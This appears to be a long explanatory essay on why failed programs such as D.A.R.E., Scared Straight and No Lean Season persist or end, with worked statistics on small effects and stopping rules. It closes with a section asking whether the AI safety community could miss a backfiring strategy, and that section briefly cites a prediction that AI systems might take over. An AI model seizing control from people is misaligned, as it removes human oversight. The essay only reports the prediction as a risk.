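The team chose Colorado, Illinois, Kentucky and Massachusetts because researchers had already run large evaluations of D.A.R.E. there, so local officials were likely to have heard the results. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, a set of notes on a talk by Weiss, adds that these were statewide evaluations with random assignment and that the team chose four districts in each state. When the study began in 2001, eight of the districts used D.A.R.E. and eight did not. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which was paying for D.A.R.E.'s new course at the time, also supported this research.

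Berman and Fox report that few officials had read the studies themselves, but almost all had read or seen something about them, and some brought out newspaper clippings. Six districts had dropped D.A.R.E. in the previous few years, and the research played a part in each decision. In one Illinois district, a health coordinator saw a critical magazine article that her husband had saved for her. In a Kentucky district, the city manager and a police lieutenant ended the program after newspaper stories confirmed what they already believed about it.

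Ignorance of the evidence therefore doesn't explain why some districts kept D.A.R.E. Weiss attributed their decisions to a mixture of "rationality and rationalization." Officials said that nobody should expect much from a drug course, that D.A.R.E. improved relations between police and pupils, or that their own version was better than most.

The study can't show how common these reasons were nationally, because the team picked places where officials were likely to be well informed. The officials were also explaining their decisions to interviewers afterward, so they may have given reasons that sounded good rather than the ones that mattered at the time.

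### Modest expectations

A school board member in Massachusetts thought it "silly" to expect D.A.R.E. alone to lower drug use. Other officials told Weiss's team that an hour a week in elementary school can't do much about a teenager's behavior five years later. Weiss had some sympathy with this view. In the Center for Court Innovation's interview *Carol Weiss, Professor of Educational Policy Emerita at Harvard Graduate School* (2008), she pointed out that a car advertisement counts as a great success if it raises sales by a percentage point or two.

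Small effects can be worth having, and trials easily miss them. Suppose that 25% of pupils would use marijuana by the end of high school and a course cuts this to 24%. Researchers would need about 29,000 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need even more, because pupils in the same school resemble one another. The six-year Illinois trial had 1,798 pupils in total, so it ruled out neither a one-point benefit nor a one-point harm. An official who hoped for the benefit would have been right that it was still possible, but had no evidence for it.

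Having no better option is a stronger argument for continuing. According to the notes on Weiss's talk, state law required districts to run some kind of drug prevention program. In the interview, Weiss said that people stick with a familiar program mainly because there are few "solutions on the shelf."

A district that has to teach something, and whose police department supplies the instructor, may lose little by keeping a useless course until a better one is available. This defense fails if the course does harm. In the 1990s it was also weaker than it seemed, because the pooled studies had already found better results from interactive courses. A district that keeps a course only to satisfy the law should look for the shortest one the law allows, which was probably shorter than 17 weekly lessons.

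### Better relations with the police

Many officials defended D.A.R.E. by citing an aim other than reducing drug use, which is known as goal substitution. One Massachusetts superintendent conceded that the program apparently couldn't show a reduction in drug use, but said the survey results on relations between children and police were positive. In Colorado, D.A.R.E. officers helped persuade frightened pupils at one high school that it was safe to return after the shootings at nearby Columbine. A Kentucky officer who had helped a child with a difficult family said a bar graph can't show that kind of help.

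A program that fails at its original aim can reasonably continue with a new one if it is tested against the new aim. Pfizer developed sildenafil (Viagra) as a heart drug, noticed that it had another effect, and ran new trials to test that effect before selling the drug for it. A drug education course that becomes a community relations program should likewise be tested for its effect on community relations before it is promoted for that purpose.

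D.A.R.E.'s website lists many benefits that researchers did not measure, including better attendance, conversations at home about drugs and a daytime rest for teachers. It quotes Richard Clayton, who ran one of the early evaluations, as saying that nobody knows how valuable such benefits are "because they weren't measured." That is a good reason to measure them, but not to assume they exist. The website also cites the paper by Birkeland and colleagues as documentation of support for D.A.R.E. The paper does document support, but its interviews recorded what officials valued and did not test whether the program delivered it.

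Researchers measured pupils' opinions of the police, with mixed results. In the Illinois trial, Rosenbaum and Hanson found an early improvement that was gone after a year. The National Institute of Justice reported in 1994 that D.A.R.E. had smaller effects on attitudes toward the police than on knowledge about drugs. Pupils in Nashville thought worse of the police after the program.

The best support for the new aim comes from *Life-Course Perspective on Adolescents' Attitudes to Police DARE, Delinquency, and Residential Segregation* (Schuck, 2013), which analyzed a longitudinal experiment with 1,773 pupils. The pupils' opinion of the police began to fall steeply in about seventh grade, but D.A.R.E. had a lasting positive effect on it, especially among African American pupils. These were probably mostly the same pupils as in the Illinois trial, so the two analyses may disagree because they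 used different methods. Even so, the evidence that D.A.R.E. improved opinions of the police is better than the evidence that it reduced drug use.

Rosenbaum rejects the new aim. He wrote in a criminology journal that D.A.R.E. "was marketed and sold exclusively for its drug prevention benefits." CrimeSolutions' description of the program's goals mostly supports him. It gives teaching pupils to refuse drugs as the main goal and improving social skills and self-esteem as secondary goals, and it does not mention relations with the police.

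"Exclusively" is too strong. *Evaluating DARE* (Aniskiewicz and Wysong, 1990) discussed several possible meanings of success for the program before the main negative findings came out. When New York City adopted D.A.R.E. in the mid-1990s, a former federal drug agent working on the city's antidrug efforts said, "Forget about the drug education." He wanted contact between pupils and officers. A city that gives this reason at the outset isn't making an excuse when it repeats it after disappointing drug results. But most parents had heard that the course would keep their children off drugs, and Congress had paid for it from a drug-prevention budget. Officials who keep the program for another reason owe those parents an explanation, and should probably pay for it from a different budget.

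They should also ask whether they could get the same benefit more cheaply or with less risk. The sheriff's department in King County, Washington, replaced its D.A.R.E. officers with school resource officers, who work in schools but are not tied to a drug curriculum. Coles (1999) reports in *Discontented, Some Districts Shifting Gears on Anti-Drug Programs* that parents at one elementary school had started a letter-writing campaign to save D.A.R.E. when there was no plan to replace it.

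An officer stationed in a school may well cost more than one who visits for an hour a week, so King County did not necessarily choose the cheaper option. It would be fairer to compare the drug lessons with having the same officer spend the same weekly hour reading with pupils or coaching a sport. If relations improved just as much, the lessons would add nothing to the new aim, and the district could drop them and avoid any harm they do.

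### "Ours is different"

Many of the officials believed their own D.A.R.E. program was better than the ones studied. Berman and Fox compare this belief to Garrison Keillor's fictional town where all the children are above average, but they also note that a poor average result doesn't rule out success in a particular place.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how often the claim could be true. Suppose that a course makes things worse by 2 percentage points on average, and that its true effect varies between sites in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The share of sites where it helps is the part of the curve above zero:

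P(effect > 0) = P(*Z* > 2 ÷ 3) ≈ 25%

Here *Z* is a standard normal variable. So officials who say their site is different are right at about one site in four. Those sites would gain an average of 1.8 points, while the other three-quarters would lose an average of 3.3 points. If eight districts all made the claim, about two would be right, and nobody could tell which two from how confident the officials were.

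A local comparison would help, but a small one proves less than people expect. Suppose that a district compares about 235 pupils who took the course with 235 similar pupils who did not, and that a quarter of pupils use drugs. The result would have a standard error of about 4 points. The best estimate of the true local effect combines that result with what is known from elsewhere:

estimate = −2 + 0.36 × (local result + 2)

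The weight of 0.36 is 3² ÷ (3² + 4²), the share of the variation in such local results that reflects real differences between sites.

| Result of the local comparison | Best estimate of the true effect | Chance that the course helps there |
|---|---|---|
| None made | −2.0 points | 25% |
| No difference | −1.3 points | 30% |
| 4-point gain | +0.2 points | 53% |
| 8-point gain | +1.6 points | 75% |

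Even a district that found a 4-point gain would have little more than an even chance of being an exception. Most districts in Weiss's study had weaker local evidence, consisting of anecdotes.

The trials gave some officials more reason than others to continue the program. According to Rosenbaum and Hanson's manuscript, it showed some benefits in urban and rural communities but not in suburban ones. A rural superintendent could cite these benefits in good faith. The evidence was weak, since the rural schools were not randomly assigned and the pattern could be chance, but it would have been enough to justify a new trial in rural schools, and perhaps to keep the program running there in the meantime.

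### Giving up something useful

People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a useful practice because they trust weak evidence against it or apply good evidence to cases it did not cover.

Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy, is an example of the first kind of mistake. Its maker withdrew it from the US market in 1983 while facing lawsuits alleging that it caused birth defects. Studies of many thousands of pregnancies did not support this claim, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same two ingredients under a new name. In the 30 years between, American women had no approved drug for the condition.

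Menopausal hormone therapy is a more complicated case, because the evidence against it came from an excellent trial. The Women's Health Initiative gave combined hormones or a placebo to 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, two-thirds of whom were 60 or older. It tested whether hormones prevented chronic disease, above all heart disease. But many women take hormones for hot flashes, which usually begin around age 50.

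The extra risks found in the trial were real but small for any one woman. For every 10,000 women taking the combined hormones for a year, there were about 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more breast cancers. There were also 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

In 2007, Jacques Rossouw and colleagues combined this trial with its companion trial of estrogen alone and grouped the women by time since menopause. A hazard ratio above 1 means that coronary heart disease occurred more often with hormones than with a placebo.

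| Years since menopause | Hazard ratio for coronary heart disease | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 | 0.76 | 0.50–1.16 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 | 0.84–1.45 |
| 20 or more | 1.28 | 1.03–1.58 |

The upward trend was statistically significant, so the heart risk seems to fall mainly on women who start hormones late. The interval for the most recent group includes 1, so the table doesn't show that hormones protect those women. Stroke risk rose by about a third, with no clear difference by age.

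A 2013 analysis by JoAnn Manson and colleagues counted several serious outcomes together. Combined hormones caused about 12 extra events per 10,000 women a year among women in their fifties and 38 among women in their seventies. Estrogen alone, which doctors give to women who have had a hysterectomy, was associated with 19 fewer events in the younger group and 51 more in the older one.

The original conclusion therefore holds up quite well for disease prevention, which is what the trial tested. A healthy woman still has no good reason to take combined hormones for that purpose. But a 52-year-old whose hot flashes keep her awake might sensibly accept a yearly risk of about 1 in 800 so that she can sleep, and the 2002 headlines did not account for women like her. Hormone use fell steeply among women of all kinds, including those taking estrogen alone.

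The harm this did is hard to estimate. According to the FDA, about 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64 in 2020, and only about 2 million women of roughly that age received a hormone prescription. Many of the others did not need one. Philip Sarrel and colleagues estimated in 2013 that avoiding estrogen had led to at least 18,600 early deaths in a decade among women in their fifties who had had hysterectomies. They applied a difference found in one subgroup of one trial to the whole country, so their estimate is weak evidence. However, breast cancer diagnoses in the United States fell by nearly 7% in 2003, and many researchers attribute part of the drop to women stopping hormones.

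Doctors can also lose the habit of using a treatment. Penn State's *The Medical Minute* (2026) describes a woman who began having hot flashes several times a day at 50. Her physician was not familiar with hormone therapy or comfortable prescribing it, and she got an estrogen patch only after a co-worker told her about a specialist clinic.

In 2003 the FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent type, on hormone therapies for menopause (Dopico, 2026, *The HRT Boomerang*). After an expert panel met in July 2025, the agency announced that November that it would remove much of the boxed text (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*). In February 2026 it approved new labels for six products, deleting the statements on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the box. It also approved new labels for three patches on October 30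 that year.

The change left some warnings in place. FDA's *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms* (2026) explains that the risks of heart disease and breast cancer still appear elsewhere on the label, and that estrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep their boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists now recommends hormones as a first choice for hot flashes, usually started before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

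The FDA may be overcorrecting. People who revive an abandoned practice need evidence as good as the evidence that ended it, and the agency's claim that randomized studies show fewer deaths among women who start within that ten-year period relies heavily on subgroups. When Manson and colleagues followed the women in both Women's Health Initiative trials for 18 years, 27.1% of those assigned to hormones had died, compared with 27.6% of those on placebo. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) cites reporting that the agency held no advisory committee meeting on the October changes and told journalists that it could supply the supporting evidence later. Reshma Ramachandran of the Yale School of Medicine warned that broad label changes could hide risks from women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers.

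### Telling a reason from an excuse

Two questions help separate a reasonable decision to continue from an excuse. Would the program's defenders have accepted the same study if its result had been favorable? What result would change their minds?

Weiss described the habit that the first question is meant to detect. People who like a program respond to a bad evaluation by saying that the study was poor, the program was too new or the staff were unskilled, while people who dislike the program promote the same findings. D.A.R.E. provides a fairly clear example. According to Youth Today, William DeJong wrote the favorable 1986 study that preceded the program's national expansion. Rosenbaum and Hanson list DeJong's published evaluation among those that relied on pupils to remember whether they had taken the course, a much weaker method than the random assignment used in later trials. Supporters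 who welcomed DeJong's result and then criticized the trials' methods were judging the studies by different standards.

The trial of Take Charge of Your Life, D.A.R.E.'s first replacement course, is harder to judge. In 2008 D.A.R.E. America's executive director, Frank Pegueros, doubted that anyone was ready to test a drug course rigorously under real conditions. He had reason to, since Hurricane Katrina had scattered the New Orleans pupils and the control schools were teaching their own drug education. Rosenbaum replied that the trial was very large and that all research on drug prevention has the same problem with control groups. Yet Pegueros was encouraged by surveys from the same project in which pupils said they liked how the officers taught. In his favor, he raised his doubts before the final results came out, when he couldn't yet know which side they would support.

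The second question works best when the defender has to name a number. A superintendent who values D.A.R.E. for police relations could agree to drop it if, two years after the lessons, its pupils think no better of the police than pupils at a comparable school. One who says the local version is different could name the local result that would prove that wrong. A defender who can't name any result that would change the decision is no longer relying on evidence, though they may have an honest reason, such as a political promise.

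A doctor in 2003 who kept prescribing hormones to 52-year-old women with severe hot flashes could have passed both tests. The doctor could have accepted the trial as sound, explained that it had mostly studied older women without severe hot flashes, and promised to stop if a trial in younger women found a large risk. A doctor who kept prescribing hormones to protect a 70-year-old woman's heart would have failed, because the trial had tested almost exactly that use.

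Critics should answer the same questions. The Kentucky officials who dropped D.A.R.E. after reading newspaper stories that matched their views made a defensible decision, but they might have dismissed a story favorable to the program as quickly as they accepted these.

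## How failed programs have been ended

Managers sometimes close a program because of the evidence, but often something else forces the decision. A funder withdraws, a new leader arrives with no attachment to the program, a critic embarrasses its supporters, or a replacement becomes available. Occasionally a program ends because the people in charge had promised to stop it if the results were bad.

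### How often public programs end

Political scientists call the deliberate ending of a policy, program or agency policy termination. Eugene Bardach drew attention to the subject in a 1976 essay, *Policy Termination as a Political Process*. He thought that endings usually come either suddenly, after a political fight, or very slowly, as money and staff dwindle. They become more likely when a new administration takes over, when people lose faith in the ideas behind a policy, or when someone reduces the harm to those who will lose by the ending. Two years later Peter deLeon listed obstacles to termination that also fit D.A.R.E.: officials dislike admitting failure, organizations adapt to survive, and supporters band together. He later argued that evaluations usually matter less than political values.

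US federal agencies appear to end more often than early counts suggested. Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed 50 years later, but his method missed any organization that both began and ended in between. David Lewis included those in a study published in 2002 and found that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell reported in 2010 that federal programs were more likely to end when the Congress in office differed politically from the one that had created them.

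None of these counts shows whether failures end sooner than successes, and many people who work in public health doubt that they do. In surveys of US health department staff that Ross Brownson and colleagues published in 2015, between 25% and 30% of respondents said that programs often or always continue when they should end. A larger share, around 40%, said that programs often or always end when they should continue, most commonly because a grant ran out. These are opinions, and staff may think too well of their own programs, but they suggest that budget cuts can end good programs as easily as bad ones.

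### Losing money or permission

Some school districts dropped D.A.R.E. because it was not on a federal list of drug-prevention programs. In 1998 the US Department of Education told schools to spend its drug-prevention grants on programs with research behind them. Three years later its expert panel named nine "exemplary" programs and 33 "promising" ones, and D.A.R.E. was not among them. Carol Weiss and her colleagues interviewed officials in 16 districts and found that some read the omission as a ban. Districts could still use an unlisted program if they produced evidence of their own, but few could afford a trial.

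Weiss's team called this "imposed use" of research. Officials didn't have to read or believe the trials, because acting on the evidence was a condition of funding. This avoids most of the obstacles in this history, including a program's intuitive appeal. But it depends heavily on the quality of the list, and a program could be listed on the basis of a few studies by its own developers. D.A.R.E. eventually responded by adopting keepin' it REAL, which was already on another federal register.

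The Justice Department's juvenile justice office, OJJDP, did not fund prison visits for young people, so it could not end them by withdrawing grants. On January 31, 2011, soon after *Beyond Scared Straight* began on television, two department officials published an article in The Baltimore Sun saying that such programs were ineffective and could harm young people. OJJDP's notice *Justice Department Discourages the Use of "Scared Straight" Programs* reports that 165 media outlets picked up the article. The office also warned that the visits might violate a federal law restricting contact between young people in the court system and adult inmates. States that broke this law could lose other federal money.

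Two of the three states in the series suspended their programs that month, before the article appeared. CBS News' *Md., Calif. Suspend 'Scared Straight' Programs* gives the dates as January 11 for California and January 25 for Maryland. The federal office had raised its concerns with state agencies directly, so it may have influenced them before it went public. California said it wanted to make sure its programs complied with the law. Maryland's corrections commissioner ordered a review after learning that the television channel was filming at three of the state's prisons. Youth Today reported in *Scared Straight Programs Closed in 2 of 3 Series' States* that South Carolina, the third state, had not stopped its program.

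Neither state gave the extra crime as its reason, which may help explain why the SQUIRES tours at San Quentin were running again by April 2013. *The Impact SQUIRES Has on At-Risk Kids* (Swain, 2013) describes a Los Angeles police officer who brought 23 youngsters on what was at least his third trip and said, "This works." Six years later, the prison's newspaper said that SQUIRES "is not Scared Straight" because it appeals to feelings rather than fear. The same article, Henry's *WALL CITY VOLUME 1* (2019), acknowledges that the program does not formally monitor its results. It cites an early study in which participants went on to commit fewer offenses but omits the unfavorable 1983 trial.

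California's corrections department (CDCR) suspended the visits in 2011, but the state has since added new ones. In November 2023 nine young people toured a prison near San Diego in the first session of another program. *RJD holds first youth diversion program* (Amador, 2023) reports that they arrived defiant and left promising to attend school every day. A third prison holds sessions about five times a year, according to CDCR's *Corcoran reaches youth via diversion* (2024). It is unclear whether Maryland ever resumed its visits.

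A suspension on legal grounds leaves officials free to resume a program once they believe it complies with the law. Cutting off money has little effect on a program that costs almost nothing. Lee reports in *Scared Straight Continues, Despite Misgivings* that neither the state nor the federal government would fund jail tours in Georgia, but at least one county jail kept hosting them. Regulators can stop doctors from using a drug by having it withdrawn from sale, but nobody has equivalent power over a sheriff, who controls the jail and needs only a few hours to host a tour.

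### New leaders and public arguments

Individual officials made some of the best-known decisions to drop D.A.R.E. Seattle's police chief, Norm Stamper, ended it in 1996 and called it an "enormous failure," which drew national attention, according to Berman and Fox. Ross "Rocky" Anderson became mayor of Salt Lake City in January 2000 and pulled the program from the city's schools that summer. He called it "a fraud on the people of America" and wanted a course shown to reduce drug use.

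Anderson's opponents gave little evidence in the replies that Reason's *DARE Aware* collected. Glenn Levant said he was willing to debate whether D.A.R.E. worked but offered no evidence that it did. The head of the state's D.A.R.E. officers' association said she had no statistics: "Our strongest numbers are the numbers that don't show up." A local newspaper and a television station sided with the mayor, while acknowledging that D.A.R.E. was popular.

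Unlike a school superintendent, Stamper and Anderson had authority over the instructors, who were city police officers. Neither man had founded the program. Someone without any authority can also start the process. In one Massachusetts town that Weiss's team studied, a persistent local critic used the negative findings to persuade the governing board to drop D.A.R.E. over the superintendent's objections.

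These cases don't show that a determined leader is enough, because leaders who end a popular program make the news and those who consider it but back down usually don't. Most districts still had D.A.R.E. after Anderson's decision. A later leader can also bring a program back, as the sheriff in Douglas County, Illinois, did with D.A.R.E.

### Planned withdrawal in health care

Medicine has gone furthest in planning and testing ways to end practices, which researchers call de-implementation. Niven and colleagues found in a scoping review that active efforts to change a practice were the most likely to reduce its use, but only one of the 109 publications they included was a randomized trial. The field has grown quickly since. In 2022 Aleksi Raudasoja and colleagues, using a broader search, counted 227 randomized trials of efforts to reduce low-value care.

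The typical effect is modest, with a median reduction of 17% in the review described earlier. Two well-known trials show more clearly what the efforts involve.

Cara Tannenbaum and colleagues (2014) worked with pharmacies in Quebec to recruit 303 older people who were long-term users of benzodiazepines, a type of sedative. Half received a booklet that explained the risks, suggested alternatives and set out a schedule for tapering off over about five months. Six months later, 27% of them had stopped, compared with 5% of the others. The booklet went directly to the patients, who could then raise the subject with their doctors.

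Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to get doctors in 47 US practices to prescribe fewer antibiotics for coughs and colds that antibiotics can't treat. Requiring doctors to type a justification into the patient's record cut these prescriptions by 7 percentage points more than in practices that did not use this method. Monthly emails comparing each doctor with the best performers cut them by 5 points more than in practices without the emails. Suggesting other treatments on the screen may also have helped, but the result was compatible with no effect. Offering a substitute may therefore not be enough on its own, even when it is easy to select.

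The improvement also faded. A year after the researchers removed the prompts, unnecessary prescribing had risen from 6% to 10% among the doctors who had been typing justifications, while it had fallen from 14% to 12% in the comparison practices. Niven and colleagues found only two publications on how to keep an abandoned practice from returning, as one did in California's prisons.

### No Lean Season

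The best-known case of a charity ending its own program after a bad trial comes from northern Bangladesh. Work and food are scarce there every autumn, before the main rice harvest. Many landless families send a man to work elsewhere in the country, but others can't afford the fare and the first few nights' lodging. No Lean Season, run by the nonprofit Evidence Action with a local partner, lent these families about $20 without interest if someone agreed to go.

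The early evidence was unusually good. VoxDev's *The path to scale* reports that in the first trial, in 2008, the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%. Families spent 30–35% more, and each person ate an extra 550 to 700 calories a day. A 2013 trial failed, possibly because political violence kept people at home, but another in 2014 succeeded. In November 2017 GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities. It estimated that the program did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash.

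By then Evidence Action was testing a much larger version. It offered loans to 158,155 households in 2017, up from 16,268 the year before, and the Global Innovation Fund helped pay for a randomized trial of the expansion. The preliminary results showed no effect on migration, income or consumption, as GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains.

| Year | Scale | Change in share of households sending a migrant |
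|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 households in the trial | +22 points |
| 2013 | Small trial, unpublished | No increase |
| 2014 | 5,764 households in the trial | +25 to +40 points |
| 2017 | 158,155 households offered loans | No detectable effect |
| 2018 | More than 150,000 households | +12 points in the original districts, none in the new ones |

The most likely explanation is that the loans went to people who would have migrated anyway. The Economist's *More is less* reports that recruiters seem to have had a target of 450 migrants each. Suppose that of every 100 eligible households, 35 would send a migrant anyway, 25 would do so only with a loan and 40 never would. A recruiter has time to visit 40 of them. If he chooses at random, he makes 24 loans, and ten of those produce a trip that would not otherwise have happened. If he starts with the 35 that would send a migrant anyway, he makes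 about 37 loans but produces only about two extra trips. He makes more loans, but the program's effect falls by four-fifths, and without a comparison group his managers would think he had done better.

GiveWell responded by lowering the share of the migration effect in the 2014 trial's best arm that it expected the full-scale program to achieve from 80% to 40%, which halved the estimated value per dollar. In late 2018, GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed to take No Lean Season off the list, and Evidence Action stopped raising money for it. Evidence Action still had more than two years of funding left, so it kept the program open, changed the instructions to recruiters and ran a second large trial.

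No Lean Season ended after problems with its local partner. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, program staff reported in February 2019 that the partner had told them of improperly granted government licenses and an official's request for a bribe. Evidence Action ended the partnership. An outside law firm could establish little more because the partner largely did not cooperate. After the 2017 result, Evidence Action decided that the program wasn't worth the expense of finding and supporting a new partner. It announced the closure that June without waiting for the second trial. GiveWell asked Evidence Action to move the remaining money it had received through GiveWell to its deworming program.

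The second trial went somewhat better than the first. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2018 the offer raised migration by 12 points in the two districts where it had been piloted, but had no effect in the six new ones. Only a little over half the households assigned to receive an offer remembered getting one. The researchers estimate that recruiters put nearly twice as much effort into people who would have gone anyway as into those who needed the loan.

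So Evidence Action may have closed a program that still worked in two districts. But if the best pilot result was 40 points, GiveWell's lowered forecast implied a gain of 16 points, and the actual gain was smaller than that even in the better districts. Evidence Action would probably have reached the same decision about the program as a whole if it had waited for the new result. GiveWell said it did not consider the program "bad" or "ineffective," only unlikely to be among the best uses of the money.

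### Why Evidence Action could stop

Several things made this easier than ending D.A.R.E. Evidence Action arranged the trial as part of the expansion, so the poor results came in the first year at full scale rather than after a decade. Its main funders valued candor, and GiveWell wrote that the openness had increased its confidence in the organization. Evidence Action's staff also had other programs to work on, while D.A.R.E. America had only D.A.R.E.

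Another reason is that the people who stood to lose were poor laborers in Bangladesh, who had no vote in the matter and no easy way to lobby a charity based in the United States. Programs are easier to end when their beneficiaries can't object, whether or not ending them is right.

Evidence Action had also promised to end any program that its tests showed was having no impact. "We'll shut it down," Karen Levy, who worked there, told a reporter, according to the public radio station WJCT (2019). The promise probably made the bad result harder to explain away, but it specified no threshold or date. When the result came, Evidence Action revised the program and tried again, which was reasonable given the earlier successes. D.A.R.E. also revised its program and tried again, but Evidence Action tested its revision at once.

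One famous case can't show how often this happens, and it is famous partly because such cases are rare. GiveWell said that very few of the hundreds of organizations it had dealt with had put their programs through a comparable test. Evidence Action's *Exited programs* describes three other cases. The organization decided not to expand an HIV-education course in Botswana after an ambiguous trial, and dropped a nutrition campaign in Kenya when problems with the evaluation made the results inconclusive. A Kenyan tutoring program ended for lack of money, even though its volunteers reported good progress.

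All four examples come from one organization's account of its own work, and none of the programs was old. Evidence Action has shown that a group can end a program in its first few years, before thousands of jobs depend on it. Brazil's health ministry also acted on bad results, but it repaired #Tamojunto instead of ending it. Neither case shows how to end a program that has been in most of a country's schools for 20 years.

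### Writing the ending in advance

A stopping rule ends or suspends a program if a result specified in advance occurs. Medical trials often have one, and an independent board checks the results against it. Social programs rarely do, though some legislatures have tried a cruder version. In 1976 Colorado passed the first "sunset" law, under which agencies expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew them. The expiry date forces lawmakers to decide, but it doesn't specify what evidence they should base the decision on. Dozens of states copied the law, but several later gave it up because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

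A school district introducing a drug-education course taught by police officers could adopt a rule like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Forty middle schools volunteer. A public drawing picks 20 to teach the course in 2027–28, and the other 20 wait. |
| Outcome | The share of pupils who report drinking alcohol in the past 30 days, surveyed two years after the lessons |
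| Threshold | The course ends unless that share is at least 2 percentage points lower in the schools that taught it. |
| Date | Results are due by September 1, 2030. If there are none, the course stops until there are. |
| Who decides | A university team with no tie to the course or the police reports the result. The course then ends automatically unless the school board votes in public to keep it and gives its reasons in writing. |
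| Staff | Officers return to other duties at the same rank and pay. The coordinator gets an equivalent job for at least a year. |

The deadline matters because California's officials once responded to a bad result by ending the evaluation of SQUIRES and keeping the program. The guarantee to staff follows Bardach's advice to reduce the harm that ending a program causes, and should make the instructors less afraid of the survey.

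The threshold is the hardest part to choose. If 100 pupils in each school answer the survey and about a quarter of them drink, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, after allowing for similarities among pupils at the same school. The table compares the sample rule with a stricter one that keeps the course only if the benefit is statistically significant.

| True effect of the course on drinking | Chance of keeping it under the sample rule | Chance under the stricter rule |
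|---|---|---|
| 2 points more | 2% | Less than 1% |
| None | 16% | 3% |
| 2 points less | 50% | 17% |
| 4 points less | 84% | 52% |

Under the stricter rule, a board would almost never keep a useless course, but nearly half the time it would drop one that cuts drinking by 4 points. The board might accept that if it has a good alternative ready, but if it would otherwise teach nothing, it should prefer the lenient rule or pay for a larger trial. It has to choose the rule before the results come in, while nobody knows which one will favor the course.

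A determined board could still override the rule or write one so easy that any course would pass. The district could make both harder by publishing the rule before the first lesson and asking the course's critics to agree to it as well. If the course then passed, critics who still wanted to end it would have to explain why.

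## Could the AI safety community recognize a strategy that backfired?

The artificial intelligence (AI) safety community consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and laboratory staff who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it. Its members disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should be building the most powerful systems yet. A school board can write a stopping rule for a drug education course because it can compare schools, run a survey and wait a few years. The AI safety community can rarely do all three for its biggest decisions.

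The AI safety community has relied on five main strategies. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) describes most of the possible harms below.

| Strategy | Intended effect | Possible backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | AI systems become easier to understand and control | The same methods make the systems more useful, which attracts money and speeds up development |
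| Work inside leading laboratories | Careful people influence the decisions that matter | The race gains another strong competitor |
| Voluntary commitments | Companies adopt tests and safeguards before any law requires them | The public feels safer than it is |
| Regulation | Every company has to meet a standard | A bad law increases the danger or gives a few people too much power |
| Public warning | Voters and politicians demand caution | Opponents organize, and the issue becomes partisan |

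### The argument for doubt

The case for thinking that the community might miss its own failure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of these strategies may do more harm than good.
2. To recognize this, people need an outcome they can measure, a comparison and enough time.
3. The largest strategies lack all three.
4. So a strategy could backfire without anyone recognizing it.

The first premise has support inside the community. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as putting the odds of doing good rather than harm at "worse than 51/49". Karnofsky still considers AI safety a great cause to work in. Schmied estimates a chance of about 60% that the community has done more good than harm so far, but has little confidence in that number.

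The premise requires only that harm be a serious possibility, so the list doesn't have to prove harm. A skeptic could fairly object to treating it as proof, since anybody could write such a list about any ambitious project. Hospitals, for example, save lives even though they also spread infections and misdiagnose people.

The second premise is too strict, because people sometimes recognize harm without a formal comparison. In 1961 doctors worked out that thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for nausea, was causing severe limb defects. They didn't need a trial because those defects were otherwise very rare. But the harms that critics attribute to AI safety work, such as faster AI progress and political hostility to regulation, have many other causes. That makes them easy to miss, like the extra deaths from the heart drugs in the CAST trial.

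The strongest objection is to the third premise. Researchers can measure intermediate outcomes, such as whether a company kept a promise, how much investors spent after a product came out, and how legislators voted. They can also compare countries and companies. These measurements are useful, but most of them are surrogate outcomes, like the passage of a safety law, which may not reduce the risk.

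Even the final outcome would teach people surprisingly little. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without some strategy, and that the strategy either lowers it to 8% or raises it to 12%, with equal probability. If no catastrophe happens, the chance that the strategy was harmful becomes:

0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.92) ≈ 49%

That figure is almost unchanged. If a catastrophe does happen, it rises to 60%, but there may be nobody left to use the information.

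Time may also be short. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November of that year the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, nobody will have time to learn from a strategy adopted now. The Illinois study of D.A.R.E., by comparison, followed its pupils for more than six years. Progress may turn out to be slower than Christiano predicted, but more time alone wouldn't be enough. People still disagree about decisions from 2015 and 2017, mainly because they can't observe what would have happened if somebody had decided differently.

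So the conclusion stands, but it is only that the community could fail to recognize a strategy that backfired, and it could equally fail to recognize one that succeeded. Critics who are certain that the community has made things worse and supporters who are certain that it has helped both lack a comparison with what would have happened without its work.

### Laboratories founded by people worried about AI

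The most serious accusation is that people who feared a race to build powerful AI helped start one. Schmied writes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference run by an institute working on the dangers of AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a warning about AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. People who left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, a longtime funder of AI safety research, led its first investment round.

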